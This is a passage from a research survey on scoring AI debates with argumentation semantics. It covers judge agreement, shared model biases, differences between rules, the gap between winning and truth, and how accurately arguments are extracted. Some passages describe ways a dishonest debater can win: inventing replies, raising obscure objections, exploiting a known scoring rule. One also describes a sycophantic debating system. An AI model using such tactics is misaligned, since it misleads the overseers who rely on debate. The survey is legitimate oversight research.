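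Computed verdicts have some of this instability too, because models supply the graph's arrows and scores. Anyone who saves the graph can reproduce the verdict exactly, but rebuilding the graph from the transcript may produce a different one.

Repeatability also doesn't show that a judge is good, since a judge that always picked the first speaker would be perfectly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a judge can score above 0.95 for agreement with itself, where 1 is perfect, and still be severely biased by the order of the answers.

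### How much holistic judges disagree

Studies of agreement between rankings often use Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of items and compares how two rankings order them:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five model judges decide 4,000 head-to-head comparisons among nine systems, then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with one based on human votes. Agreement with the human ranking was 0.889 for two judges, 0.667 for two others and 0.167 for the fifth. The best two judges therefore each ordered about two of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the human voters, and the worst about 15.

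Those judges compared ordinary answers. Some models have done better at judging debate speeches. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some agreed with human raters as well as the raters agreed with one another, and that Alibaba's Qwen-72B agreed with them slightly more closely. Model size predicted performance poorly, since much smaller Qwen models outperformed GPT-4o.

Having judges argue among themselves doesn't seem to make their verdicts more consistent. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired a judge with a critic that challenged its verdict. On its own, one judge kept 77.2% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. With DeepSeek-V3 as critic, it kept 59.4% after one round and 61.7% after three.

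### The GRASP agreement experiment

The most direct test of whether a graph improves agreement comes from Misra and colleagues, who built a dataset called StructDebate for it. The dataset covers 50 motions, such as breaking up dominant technology monopolies or abolishing the minimum wage. Five models wrote its 7,000 arguments in 300 debates (the 250 self-debates and 50 argument pools described earlier). The prompts assigned each argument one of six angles (economic, legal, moral, political, social or technological) and asked for plain, analytical prose without rhetorical flourish.

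Six other models, from six companies, served as judges. Under direct ranking, each judge read a whole debate and ranked its arguments from strongest to weakest. Under GRASP, each judge supplied only the pairwise attack scores, and the formula produced the ranking. Under a third method, each judge received an explanation of structural sufficiency and ranked the arguments by it directly, without computing anything. The table shows the average agreement between pairs of judges. "Top three" is the overlap between the two judges' three highest-ranked arguments.

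| Method | Tau, pools | Tau, debates | Top three, pools | Top three, debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.337 | 0.309 | 0.385 | 0.410 |
| Direct ranking with the definition | 0.393 | 0.064 | 0.208 | 0.251 |
| GRASP | 0.623 | 0.626 | 0.509 | 0.487 |

Two judges ranking directly would disagree on the order of about 66 of the 190 pairs in a 20-argument debate, compared with about 36 under GRASP. An argument for requiring warrants instead of allowing stop-and-frisk searches ranked first for five judges and second for the sixth under GRASP, but anywhere from fifth to last under direct ranking. Tau improved by nearly the same amount in pools and debates, and judges also agreed more under GRASP when the rankings were restricted to arguments from a single angle.

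Judges' agreement on the top of the ranking improved much less. In debates, the overlap between their top three rose from 0.410 to 0.487. This matters if the side with the best argument wins, but the experiment did not measure how often judges would agree on a winner.

Explaining the criterion slightly increased agreement in pools but almost eliminated it in debates. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that explicit rubrics made model judges more consistent, but a rubric usually lists qualities to look for, whereas structural sufficiency requires a judge to work out which arguments attack which and then trace the replies. Doing that for 190 pairs in one answer is difficult, and models that take different shortcuts will disagree. Two other prompts also lowered tau, one telling judges to weigh logic and impact and the other telling them to compare arguments for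 logical dominance.

For the definition prompt, Misra and colleagues report that, in pools, the judge farthest from the consensus was on average 3,597 swaps away from it, but two rankings of 40 arguments can differ by at most 780 swaps. The rankings or the calculation for this baseline may be wrong, though the main comparison between direct ranking and GRASP doesn't depend on them.

### Similar scores can still give different graphs

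Misra and colleagues attribute the improvement to the pairwise scores. For most pairs of judges, the correlation between attack scores was between 0.55 and 0.95. But correlation only measures whether scores rise and fall together. Some judges gave a positive attack score to nearly every pair of arguments, others to only 50% to 65% of pairs. When the researchers took one debate and kept only attacks scored above 0.6, the six judges' graphs were visibly different.

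GRASP avoids this problem by using the raw scores, which grounded semantics can't do because an attack is either in the graph or not. Suppose two judges score d's attack on c in the patch debate at 0.65 and 0.55, and give the other three attacks full strength. With a threshold of 0.6, the first judge's graph keeps the attack, and grounded semantics accepts r. The second judge's graph drops it, so nothing attacks c, and grounded semantics rejects r. GRASP ranks the five arguments in the same order for both judges, and the strength of r changes only from 0.88 to 0.84.

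The agreement result therefore doesn't hold for every computed verdict. When a system converts scores into yes-or-no arrows, or a claim's strength into a yes-or-no answer, a small disagreement can produce opposite winners.

### Where the extra agreement comes from

Much of the gain could come from averaging. A judge that ranks a debate directly answers one request, while a GRASP judge answers 380, and each argument's score draws on 19 incoming attacks. If the errors in the 19 attack scores were independent, averaging them would make the error about 4.4 times smaller (the square root of 19). Two noisy judges would then agree more closely even if the formula contributed nothing beyond averaging.

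The paper's own figures support this explanation. The GRASP ranking is close to the reverse order of total incoming attack, with a rank correlation of about −0.96. One variant first scales down all the attack scores. Because defence multiplies two attack scores together, this shrinks defence far more than attack and almost removes it from the calculation. The variant's ranking is almost exactly the reverse order of total incoming attack, with correlations of −1.000 in pools and −0.998 in debates. Judges using it still reached a tau of 0.604 and 0.607, keeping over 90% of GRASP's improvement on direct ranking. Sorting arguments by total incoming attack would probably have done nearly as well.

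Misra and colleagues reply that agreement with a simple sum doesn't make the two methods equivalent. They also tested GRASP on artificial graphs, most with four to six arguments, where their definition of structural sufficiency requires certain arguments to outrank others. GRASP broke 0.3% of these requirements, while a formula that uses only total incoming attack broke 22.8%. GRASP should do well on this test because they designed it to capture that definition, but the result does show that tracing defence matters in short chains like the patch debate. StructDebate may contain few such chains, because its prompts required only the side opposing the motion to address the previous turn.

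A fairer baseline would give direct judging the same number of requests, for example by asking which argument in each pair is stronger and adding up the wins. If agreement rose to about 0.6 there too, most of the improvement would be due to asking many small questions, so it wouldn't be evidence for argumentation semantics.

### Agreement and shared mistakes

High agreement doesn't show that a ranking is good. Every judge would agree perfectly on alphabetical order. The more realistic worry is that the models share a bias, and averaging leaves shared biases in place. Write the attack score that a judge gives to argument i against argument j as the sum of how heavily j really is under attack ($t_j$), a bias that all the judges share about j ($b_j$), and the judge's own error on that pair ($e_{ij}$). Averaging over n attackers gives

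$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} W_{ij} = t_j + b_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} e_{ij}$$

The last term shrinks as n grows, so the judges' rankings converge on $t_j + b_j$. No measure of agreement can separate $t_j$ from $b_j$. If all six judges overestimated attacks on short arguments, GRASP would rank short arguments too low, and the judges' rankings would still agree.

Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, found this kind of agreement among judges of debate responses. They had six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the responses, then compared the ratings with the official labels from a competition. The models' ratings correlated strongly with one another, especially between models from the same company (0.844 for two Claude models). But the models scored only 0.21 to 0.29 against the official labels on whether a response was factually sound and supported by evidence. These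 are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The organisers' baseline scored 0.38 with perfect recall and low precision, as would be expected from a program that approves everything.

In one exchange, a simulated user argued that the Earth is not flat. The debating system was supposed to argue the other side but agreed with the user. The official annotators failed its response on all four criteria, but all six judges passed it on all four.

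Adding more judges has the same limitation. Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would produce a correct majority 84% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that juries of models failed to improve reliability for this reason. The GRASP judges came from six different companies, which rules out the close similarities expected among models from a single company, but not biases common to most language models.

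GRASP's settings give another reason not to treat agreement as correctness. Misra and colleagues found almost the same agreement, about 0.624, with the weight on defence set to 0.6 and to 0.25. (The second setting also used different damping, which does not affect the final strengths.) In the patch debate, argument d ranks third with a weight of 0.6 and first with a weight of 0.25. At most one of these rankings can be right, and the agreement score gives no reason to prefer either.

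### Different rules on the same graph

Even if every judge read the arguments correctly and drew the same graph, the verdict would still depend on the rule used to evaluate the graph. In the full patch debate, the defender wins under grounded semantics, but the critic wins under DF-QuAD with the usual cut-off.

Part of the conflict is between yes-or-no rules and numerical ones, but numerical rules also give conflicting results. *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues, 2016) applies several numerical rules to a graph of five arguments, relabelled here as u, v, w, x and y to avoid confusion with the patch debate. Nothing attacks u, which attacks v and w. Both v and w attack x, x attacks y, and y attacks w.

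Every rule tried on this graph ranked u first and w last, but the rules disagreed about v and x. Argument v has one attacker, u, which is the strongest argument in the graph. Argument x has two attackers, both weakened by u. The Categoriser, a rule much like GRASP without defence, ranks x above v because x's attackers are weak. The Discussion-based semantics counts attackers first, so it ranks v above x.

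Both preferences sound reasonable, and Bonzon and colleagues list them as formal principles. One requires the argument with fewer attackers to rank higher. The other requires an argument to rank below its rival if one of its attackers is stronger than all of the rival's attackers. No ranking rule can satisfy both on every graph, so better engineering won't remove this disagreement.

The Categoriser also ranks y above x, although grounded semantics accepts x and rejects y. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) notes that, in general, the Categoriser's ranking need not match acceptance under the classical rules. With its standard settings, GRASP ranks b and r above d in the patch debate. This violates an even more basic principle, that an argument nothing attacks should outrank any argument under attack. All the rules just named satisfy that principle.

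Two common alternatives to DF-QuAD add up strengths where DF-QuAD multiplies. Let s be the total strength of an argument's supporters minus the total strength of its attackers, and τ its base score. Quadratic energy semantics computes $E = s^2/(1+s^2)$, then gives the argument a strength of

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau(1-E) & \text{if } s \le 0 \\ \tau + (1-\tau)E & \text{if } s > 0 \end{cases}$$

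Euler-based semantics uses

$$\sigma = 1 - \frac{1-\tau^2}{1+\tau e^{s}}$$

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, compare these rules on a small debate about AI and employment. The claim has a base score of 0.5, one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its final score is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under the Euler-based rule. With a cut-off of 0.5, the claim fails under all three rules. The paper also prints 0.62 for a fourth rule, which would reverse the verdict, but that rule's formula gives 0.35, so the claim fails there too.

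Real reversals are easy to construct, though. Suppose the critic of the patch makes one objection of strength 0.8, and the defender answers it only with two successful tests, each supporting r with strength 0.45. The supports add up to 0.9, which is more than the objection, but DF-QuAD combines them to only about 0.70, which is less.

| Rule | Full patch debate | One objection, two supporting tests |
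|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Accepted | Rejected (ignores support) |
| DF-QuAD | 0.344, fails | 0.449, fails |
| Quadratic energy | 0.425, fails | 0.505, passes |
| Euler-based | 0.434, fails | 0.517, passes |

The difference comes from what *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* (2018) calls saturation. Under DF-QuAD, each extra supporter adds less as the combined support approaches 1, and once one supporter has full strength, further ones add nothing. This partly protects against a debater who piles up weak points, but it also discounts separate pieces of evidence that deserve to count in full. The Euler-based rule, oddly, treats attack and support unequally, and it never changes the strength of an argument with a base score of 0 or 1, however many arguments attack or support it.

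Researchers choose among these rules case by case. Han and colleagues, for example, used DF-QuAD for debates and quadratic energy for retrieved evidence. That is reasonable in research, but the operator of a system that judges live debates would need to set the rule, base scores and cut-off before anyone sees the arguments. Otherwise, the operator could work out the result under each rule and keep the one that favours their side.

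## What winning on the graph says about truth and persuasion

Developers who use debate to supervise AI systems want true answers, but a semantics computes only which claims survive the attacks in the graph. A surviving claim may be false, and it may fail to convince an audience. An operator who fixes the rule, base scores and cut-off in advance therefore still has to decide what a win means.

### Three ways to win

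For Misra and colleagues, survival means structural sufficiency, which requires only that some argument in the graph attacks each of an argument's attackers. They draw four axioms from this definition:

1. *Attack sensitivity*: an argument is not sufficient if nothing attacks one of its attackers.
2. *Defence reinstatement*: attacking an attacker neutralises its attack.
3. *Structural locality*: one argument can affect whether another is sufficient only if a path of arrows leads from it to the other.
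4. *Baseline sufficiency*: an argument with no attackers is sufficient.

None of the axioms concerns truth, and the defence axiom doesn't require a good counterattack. The property doesn't identify a winner either, since both r and its attacker a have it in the full patch debate. Any two arguments that attack only each other also have it, because each attacks its own attacker.

An older standard, global sufficiency, can require an argument to withstand objections that people could anticipate. Structural sufficiency counts only the objections in the graph, so a claim can meet it because its opponent argued badly.

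The three kinds of success can go to three different debaters. Suppose three AI systems argue about why a server crashed.

| Answer | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The patch caused it | The first crash came before the patch | None |
| A configuration change caused it | That change was made on another server | It was copied to this server overnight |
| A faulty memory chip caused it | The chip passed a test this morning | None |

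The system that blames the patch tells a vivid story about a missing safety check and persuades most of the audience. Grounded semantics accepts only the configuration change, because it is the only answer with a reply to its objection, even though that reply is false. The result is the same if the graph also shows the three answers attacking one another. The real cause is the memory chip, but its defender never answers the objection by explaining that the chip fails only when it is hot.

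Most AI debates have only two sides, so at least two of the three measures must give the same winner, which makes the measures easy to confuse. In the patch debate too, an argument can survive without being true. If the defender made up argument d, and production leaves the second caller enabled, grounded semantics still accepts r.

The more persuasive side can also be wrong when no formal semantics decides the debate. Carro and colleagues had panels of model judges discuss a debate before deciding. On panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one, even when the judges who were right had reported more confidence. The pattern reversed on diverse panels.

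### GRASP scores and human votes

Misra and colleagues tested whether survival on the graph predicts persuasion. They took 6,967 online debates in which people had voted on which side was more convincing, calculated GRASP scores for the arguments, and added up each side's scores. They used 1,250 debates to choose the settings and tested the method on the other 5,717.

The side with the higher total was the more convincing one in 49.3% of the test debates. The difference in scores had almost no rank correlation with the margin of the vote (−0.009). Simpler graph measures did no better than 50.8%. A rule that ignored the arguments and always picked the side against the motion would have beaten all of these methods, because that side won about 59% of the 6,967 debates.

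Misra and colleagues take this as support for their view that structural sufficiency differs from persuasiveness. The lack of correlation could mean that voters don't reward surviving arguments, but it could also mean that the attack scores didn't capture which arguments survived. For this test, the scores came from RoBERTa-large-MNLI, an older natural language inference model, rather than from the large language models used in the main experiment.

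### Predicting who won

Qnt-Arg did better at predicting human decisions. Han and colleagues tested it on six collections of debates and discussions, after removing any text that announced the outcome. In the table, the direct model is a language model that reads the debate and answers. The decision model is the separate model that gives Qnt-Arg its starting estimate. The figures show the percentage of correct answers. ArgLLM and Qnt-Arg both used two levels of arguments.

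| Collection | Outcome to predict | Direct model | Decision model | ArgLLM | Qnt-Arg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change My View (online forum) | Whether a reply changed the poster's mind | 68.5 | 70.3 | 61.2 | 70.9 |
| DebateArt (debating site) | Whether the side for the motion won | 70.2 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 76.6 |
| CEDAR (Chinese debates) | Whether the affirmative side won | 58.3 | 66.5 | 51.7 | 67.9 |
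| IQ2 (public debates) | Whether the side for the motion gained more support | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| US Supreme Court | Whether the petitioner won | 77.0 | 76.6 | 65.2 | 81.0 |
| Wikipedia deletion discussions | What happened to the article | 97.4 | 97.8 | 83.6 | 97.8 |
| All 2,186 claims | | 74.38 | 76.99 | 64.64 | 78.41 |

These labels record a decision or a change of opinion. A forum user can be persuaded of a falsehood, and a court can decide a case wrongly. A system that predicted all six perfectly would reproduce the judgements of human judges, including their mistakes, and AI debate already has human judges. The test can still show whether a graph captures anything about how debates turn out.

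ArgLLM scored about ten points below the same language model answering directly, which suggests that adding a graph can hurt performance. Using a shallower tree hardly helped, with a score of 65.69%.

Qnt-Arg's lead over the decision model is small. The percentages work out to 1,714 correct predictions against 1,683. Supreme Court cases account for 22 of the 31 extra correct predictions, and on these cases a majority vote over five direct answers did better than Qnt-Arg, at 83.6%.

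Much of the accuracy also comes from the decision model's starting estimate. When a neutral 0.5 replaced it, Qnt-Arg scored 74.75%, lower than the decision model without any graph and only eight more claims right than the direct model. Removing the separate weights for the arrows as well lowered accuracy to 72.37%. When the language model that wrote the arguments also gave the starting estimate, Qnt-Arg scored 75.30%, less than one point above that model answering directly.

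The graph's overall gain came entirely from cases where the decision model gave its answer a probability below 80%. In the more confident cases, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors but introduced 33.

One comparison favours calculating the verdict over asking a language model for it. Han and colleagues gave a language model the finished graph, all its scores and the decision model's estimate, and asked it to decide. It was right 75.07% of the time, against 78.41% for DF-QuAD on the same graph. Given only the text of the arguments, the language model was right 73.92% of the time. The formula seems to use the graph better than the language model does. However, repeating the estimate would have scored 76.99%, so DF-QuAD's advantage may partly come from departing less often from a good estimate.

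### Questions with known answers

Han and colleagues also tested their methods on factual claims, using three collections with five or ten retrieved passages per claim. The labels in these collections come closer to recording truth, although the tests are not debates. In all six comparisons, a version of Qnt-Arg that calculated its verdict from the passages did worse than a decision model reading the same passages. On CONFACT, a collection of questions with conflicting evidence, it scored 70.4% with five passages, against 75.9% for the decision model. ArgRAG, an earlier system that builds a QBAF from retrieved passages, also lost all six comparisons. The best result on each collection came from a version of Qlt-Arg, which leaves the final answer to a language model.

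ARGORA has the most encouraging results on questions with known answers. Jin and colleagues ran it with three experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared it with a majority vote over three answers from the same model, given a similar reasoning prompt. The last column gives the correctness margin, which is the strength of the best correct answer minus that of the best wrong one, averaged over questions where the experts proposed both kinds of answer.

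| Test | Majority vote | ARGORA | Correctness margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.824 | 0.882 | +0.269 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.812 | 0.816 | +0.186 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.459 | 0.455 | +0.045 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.618 | 0.636 | +0.041 |
| MuSR murder mysteries | 0.632 | 0.664 | +0.021 |
| MuSR object placement | 0.511 | 0.523 | +0.003 |
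| MuSR team allocation | 0.532 | 0.564 | −0.047 |

The TruthfulQA gain was 29 more correct answers out of 500, the only gap clearly larger than chance variation in samples of this size. Arguing for and against an answer plausibly helps most when the mistake is a popular misconception that the model can already rebut. On MedQA, a vote using a plainer prompt beat ARGORA with a score of 0.822. On MuSR's stories, which require several steps of reasoning, the graph barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and on team allocation the wrong ones were stronger on average. Jin and colleagues attribute the weak results on object placement and team allocation largely to the base model.

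When the experts disagreed, the argumentation turned wrong answers into right ones more often than the reverse on every test except object placement.

These results are limited evidence about current systems for two reasons. They come from GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, and today's models make far fewer of the errors that ARGORA corrected. ARGORA also makes many more calls to the model per question than the vote does, because the model has to write and score the additional arguments. A vote with as many calls might close part of the gap.

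The experts also have no assigned opponents. A semantics that picks the right answer when honest colleagues argue could still fail when a debater knows how it calculates strength.

### From a computed win to a true claim

The case for treating a computed win as evidence of truth needs several premises:

1. If a claim is false, there is a good objection to it, and the opponent can find it.
2. The opponent has enough turns to make the objection.
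3. The defender has no equally effective reply, because the opponent can expose a false one.
4. The graph contains the objection and the replies, with the right arrows and sensible scores.
5. The semantics rejects a claim that faces an unanswered objection of this kind.

If all five hold, false claims usually lose. True claims also have to win reasonably often, and Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{win})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{win})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{win} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{win} \mid \text{false})}$$

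Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before the debate. If true claims win 80% of the time and false ones 40%, a win raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 67%. If the last speaker always wins, true and false claims win equally often, so a win is no evidence that the claim is true.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) used a simplified game to study when debate leads to the truth. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Two debaters each give an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for the possible worlds, updates them correctly after each revelation, and favours the answer closer to the resulting estimate.

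If the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the best strategy is to answer truthfully. With one more relevant feature, the debate can produce the worst possible answer. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this can happen.

A question can be unfair to the debater defending the true answer. Suppose a patch is safe only if each of ten callers limits its input, and each debater has five turns. The defender doesn't have enough turns to show that all ten do, while the critic only has to avoid mentioning the safe ones.

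A debate can also be unstable. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features are switched on, every new feature can reverse it. The judge may then switch from being nearly certain of one answer to being nearly certain of the other with every turn.

A dishonest debater can raise an obscure problem that sounds serious but has an equally obscure solution. The honest debater then has to spend at least one turn explaining the solution, and the debate may end before they can address anything else.

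Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for such failures by changing who speaks last and measuring how much the result moves. If both debaters play optimally and the change moves the judge's final estimate by δ, the debate's error is at least δ/2. Grounded semantics does badly on this check when a debate is a single chain and both sides can always find another reply. DF-QuAD looks much better, but with the usual cut-off it rejects the patch whoever speaks last, even if the patch is safe. A small effect of speaking order therefore shows only that the verdict is stable.

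Kovařík and Carey's judge can also check a feature. They can therefore leave lies out of their debate model, since an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could then test and punish it. A semantics cannot test whether an argument is true. If the critic contradicts an invented d, the graph only gains another attack, and the result depends on who replies next or on a model's estimate of which statement is more plausible. An opponent can therefore expose a false reply only if someone checks facts outside the graph.

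Their game works best when every argument is independent evidence. The judge can then apply Bayes' rule to the arguments one at a time, in any order, using how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A base score usually measures something else, such as whether the argument itself is true. "The patch compiles without errors" might deserve a base score near 1 because it is certainly true, but an unsafe patch would probably compile too, so the statement should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the patch is safe. Under DF-QuAD, with no arrow weights and nothing else in the graph, it would raise the claim's score from 0.5 to nearly 1. Designers can reduce the problem by including relevance in the base score or by weighting the arrow, as Qnt-Arg does, but the number still comes from a model's judgement.

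Kovařík and Carey set aside Dung's frameworks as less relevant to their question, which was how arguments relate to the world. Research on those frameworks takes the structure of the arguments as given. Any link between a computed win and the truth has to come from the debaters, the graph and the scores.

### Judges that check the arguments

Recent experiments suggest that debate helps weak judges mainly when the judges check the debaters' claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge received only the solver's defense of its own solution.

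Adding the critic raised macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions) by 14 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs, with no real change for the other two. One of those gains shrank to about 7 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges no longer approving wrong solutions.

The critic-judge pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, 82% of its correct verdicts involved checking the solution, compared with 31% when it had a critic. Because they studied only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a well-supported hypothesis and not a general law.

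Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case in which a critic helped a judge reject an incorrect program. The problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The solver's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible s is 2n − 1. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tested n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

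In the other case, a program gave the wrong output for n = 0, and the critic said so. The judge's table of checks listed a special case for n = 0 that did not exist in the code. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

If the critic's objections had gone unanswered, grounded semantics would have rejected both programs and so avoided the judge's error about n = 0. But it would also have rejected a correct program if a false objection had gone unanswered. It would have accepted the faulty program if the solver had replied that the code handled n = 0 separately. No semantics runs the code on that input, which would settle the matter.

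The experiment also gives reason to doubt that each later reply in a chain should reverse the verdict, as it does under grounded semantics. Where the critic helped, the judges did just as well when they saw only its opening statement, and their verdicts matched those from the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The later speeches may have added little because the critic's opening already contained something to check, and the result could differ outside code and logic puzzles.

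Debate can also fail to help a weak judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. After a standard debate, weaker judges chose the right answer 49.2% of the time, about the same as chance. When the models instead looked for the root of their disagreement and could adopt each other's answers, judges were right 62.1% of the time.

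That gain assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, and Jiang and colleagues say that a dishonest model would threaten either procedure. The result still matters for computed verdicts, because a debater changing its answer can be strong evidence about which side is right. Dung frameworks and QBAFs have arrows for attacks and supports but not for concessions, so a system would have to add a rule for them.

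### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested a semantics as the judge of debates in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and the correct answer is known. ARGORA used known answers but had no assigned opponents, Qnt-Arg used human debates and predicted their outcomes, and Misra and colleagues measured agreement between judges. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) turned exam questions with known answers into debates of up to five rounds between models, but it used blind judging rather than a semantics to decide the winner, and the defending side won if there was no clear result.

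Carro and colleagues have published data that could be used for such a test. Their experiments used 200 debates in which one side defended a true statement and the other a false one. Each debater made three short speeches, and half of the debates repeated the other half with the speeches in the opposite order. Researchers could use a model to build graphs from these transcripts without indicating which statement was true, fix the rule and cut-off in advance, and count how often the true statement won. They would need to evaluate the graphs once with neutral base scores for the two statements and once with a model's estimates, to separate the effect of the debate from the effect of those estimates. The human judges in the original experiment would provide a baseline.

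## How accurately attacks and supports are extracted from debate text

That test requires first turning the transcripts into graphs, and a single missing or misplaced arrow can make the wrong side win. Argument mining is the automatic extraction of arguments and their relations from text. Its published scores range from almost zero to above 90%, mostly because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

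### Finding, linking and labelling

An argument mining system first marks the stretches of text that make a point, which are the arguments. It then decides which argument bears on which, and labels each link as an attack or a support. Many systems do the linking and labelling together, by classifying each ordered pair of arguments as "attack", "support" or "no relation".

Researchers score the result against a graph drawn by people. Precision (P) is the share of the system's arrows that also appear in the human graph, and recall (R) is the share of the human graph's arrows that the system found. The F1 score combines them:

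$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro F1 gives a rare label as much weight as a common one.

Scores on selected pairs of arguments can make a system look better than it would be on a whole debate. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) tested labelling on a sample with about 40% supports, 20% attacks and 40% unrelated pairs. If a model detected 90% of real links and wrongly linked 10% of unrelated pairs, 93% of the links it reported on a sample with those proportions would be real. A debate of 20 arguments in which every argument after the first answers one earlier argument has 19 links among 380 ordered pairs. With the same error rates, the model would find about 17 of those links and add 36 false ones, so only 32% of the links it reported would be real.

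*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* lets a speaker's argument attack or support only arguments that came earlier in the debate. This halves the number of possible pairs and raises the model's precision to 50%, so half of the attacks and supports it extracts are still wrong.

Errors in finding the arguments lead to more errors in finding the links between them. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model lists the components of an argument, picks the main conclusion, and then looks for the premises of each conclusion in turn. On student essays, its F1 for links was 0.229 when the researchers supplied the components and 0.004 when the system had to find them. On abstracts of medical trials, the scores were 0.515 and 0.208.

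Much of that drop comes from strict scoring. A component counted only if it matched the human annotation exactly, so one extra word could make the system lose credit for the component and every link attached to it. When a person did the matching on 42 short textbook arguments and ignored small differences in wording, 81% of the links were right. That figure leaves out arguments where the system and the textbook had fewer than two components in common. Pirozelli and colleagues also found that the graphs varied considerably from one run to the next.

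A transcript of an AI debate is already divided into turns. If each turn makes one point, as in the patch debate, the system can skip the first step of dividing the text into separate arguments. It still has to divide longer speeches that make several points.

### Rebuilding the graph of a debate

Sanayei and colleagues tested models on a task close to what a debate system has to do. They started with human-drawn graphs of 19 debates from the website DebatePedia and of the three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 325 arguments and 303 links in total. They removed the links and gave the arguments, in their original order, to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B.

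The models first ranked the arguments, for comparison with QuAD's rankings on the human graphs. QuAD is the predecessor of DF-QuAD, and the two differ only when an argument has both attackers and supporters. In that case, QuAD averages the score the argument would have with only its attackers and the score it would have with only its supporters.

On DebatePedia, the average rank correlation was 0.11 when the prompt simply asked for a ranking and 0.46 when it included three worked examples that went through the links step by step. On the play, the same change raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.35. With the worked examples, the correlation was lower on the two longer acts (0.33 for the first, with 39 arguments, and 0.28 for the second, with 33) than on the last act (0.43, with 11 arguments). Llama 3.1 405B did better than the smaller Llama models. DeepSeek R1, a model trained for step-by-step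 reasoning, did worse than all four general models on DebatePedia.

The models also had to rebuild the graph. An arrow counted as correct only if both its ends and its label were right. The table gives the average F1.

| Prompt | DebatePedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| One worked example | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Three worked examples | 0.71 | 0.56 |

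The examples seem to have taught the models how many arrows to draw. Without them, GPT-4o found 75% of the DebatePedia arrows, but only 36% of the arrows it drew were correct. With three examples, both figures were 73%. In these graphs, no argument points to more than one other, so a model that has learned this pattern only has to choose one target for each argument. Some of those choices are easy, as in the paper's sample debate about random breath tests for drivers, where four of the seven arrows point to the opening claim. I expect lower scores on debates where one argument answers several others.

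All three examples came from DebatePedia, which may be why the second and third helped there but not on the play. Sanayei and colleagues also raise the possibility that the models had memorised some of the test data. Their paper doesn't report what QuAD would compute from the rebuilt graphs, so it doesn't show how much the wrong arrows would have changed the scores.

### Newer models and human disagreement

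More recent models do well when they only have to classify arguments as for or against a thesis. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly classified 91.9% of arguments from debate websites, all of which were for or against a thesis. Its accuracy was 78.0% on a collection of online comments that also included statements making no argument. The texts differ, so the extra label may not explain the whole gap, but the most common mistake was to classify a neutral statement as an argument.

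Such mistakes can favour one side. Of the neutral statements about the death penalty that the open model gpt-oss-120b misread, it labelled two-thirds as opposing the death penalty. Models also had trouble with sentences that concede something before making their main point, which are common in debates. They sometimes labelled the concession instead of the main point.

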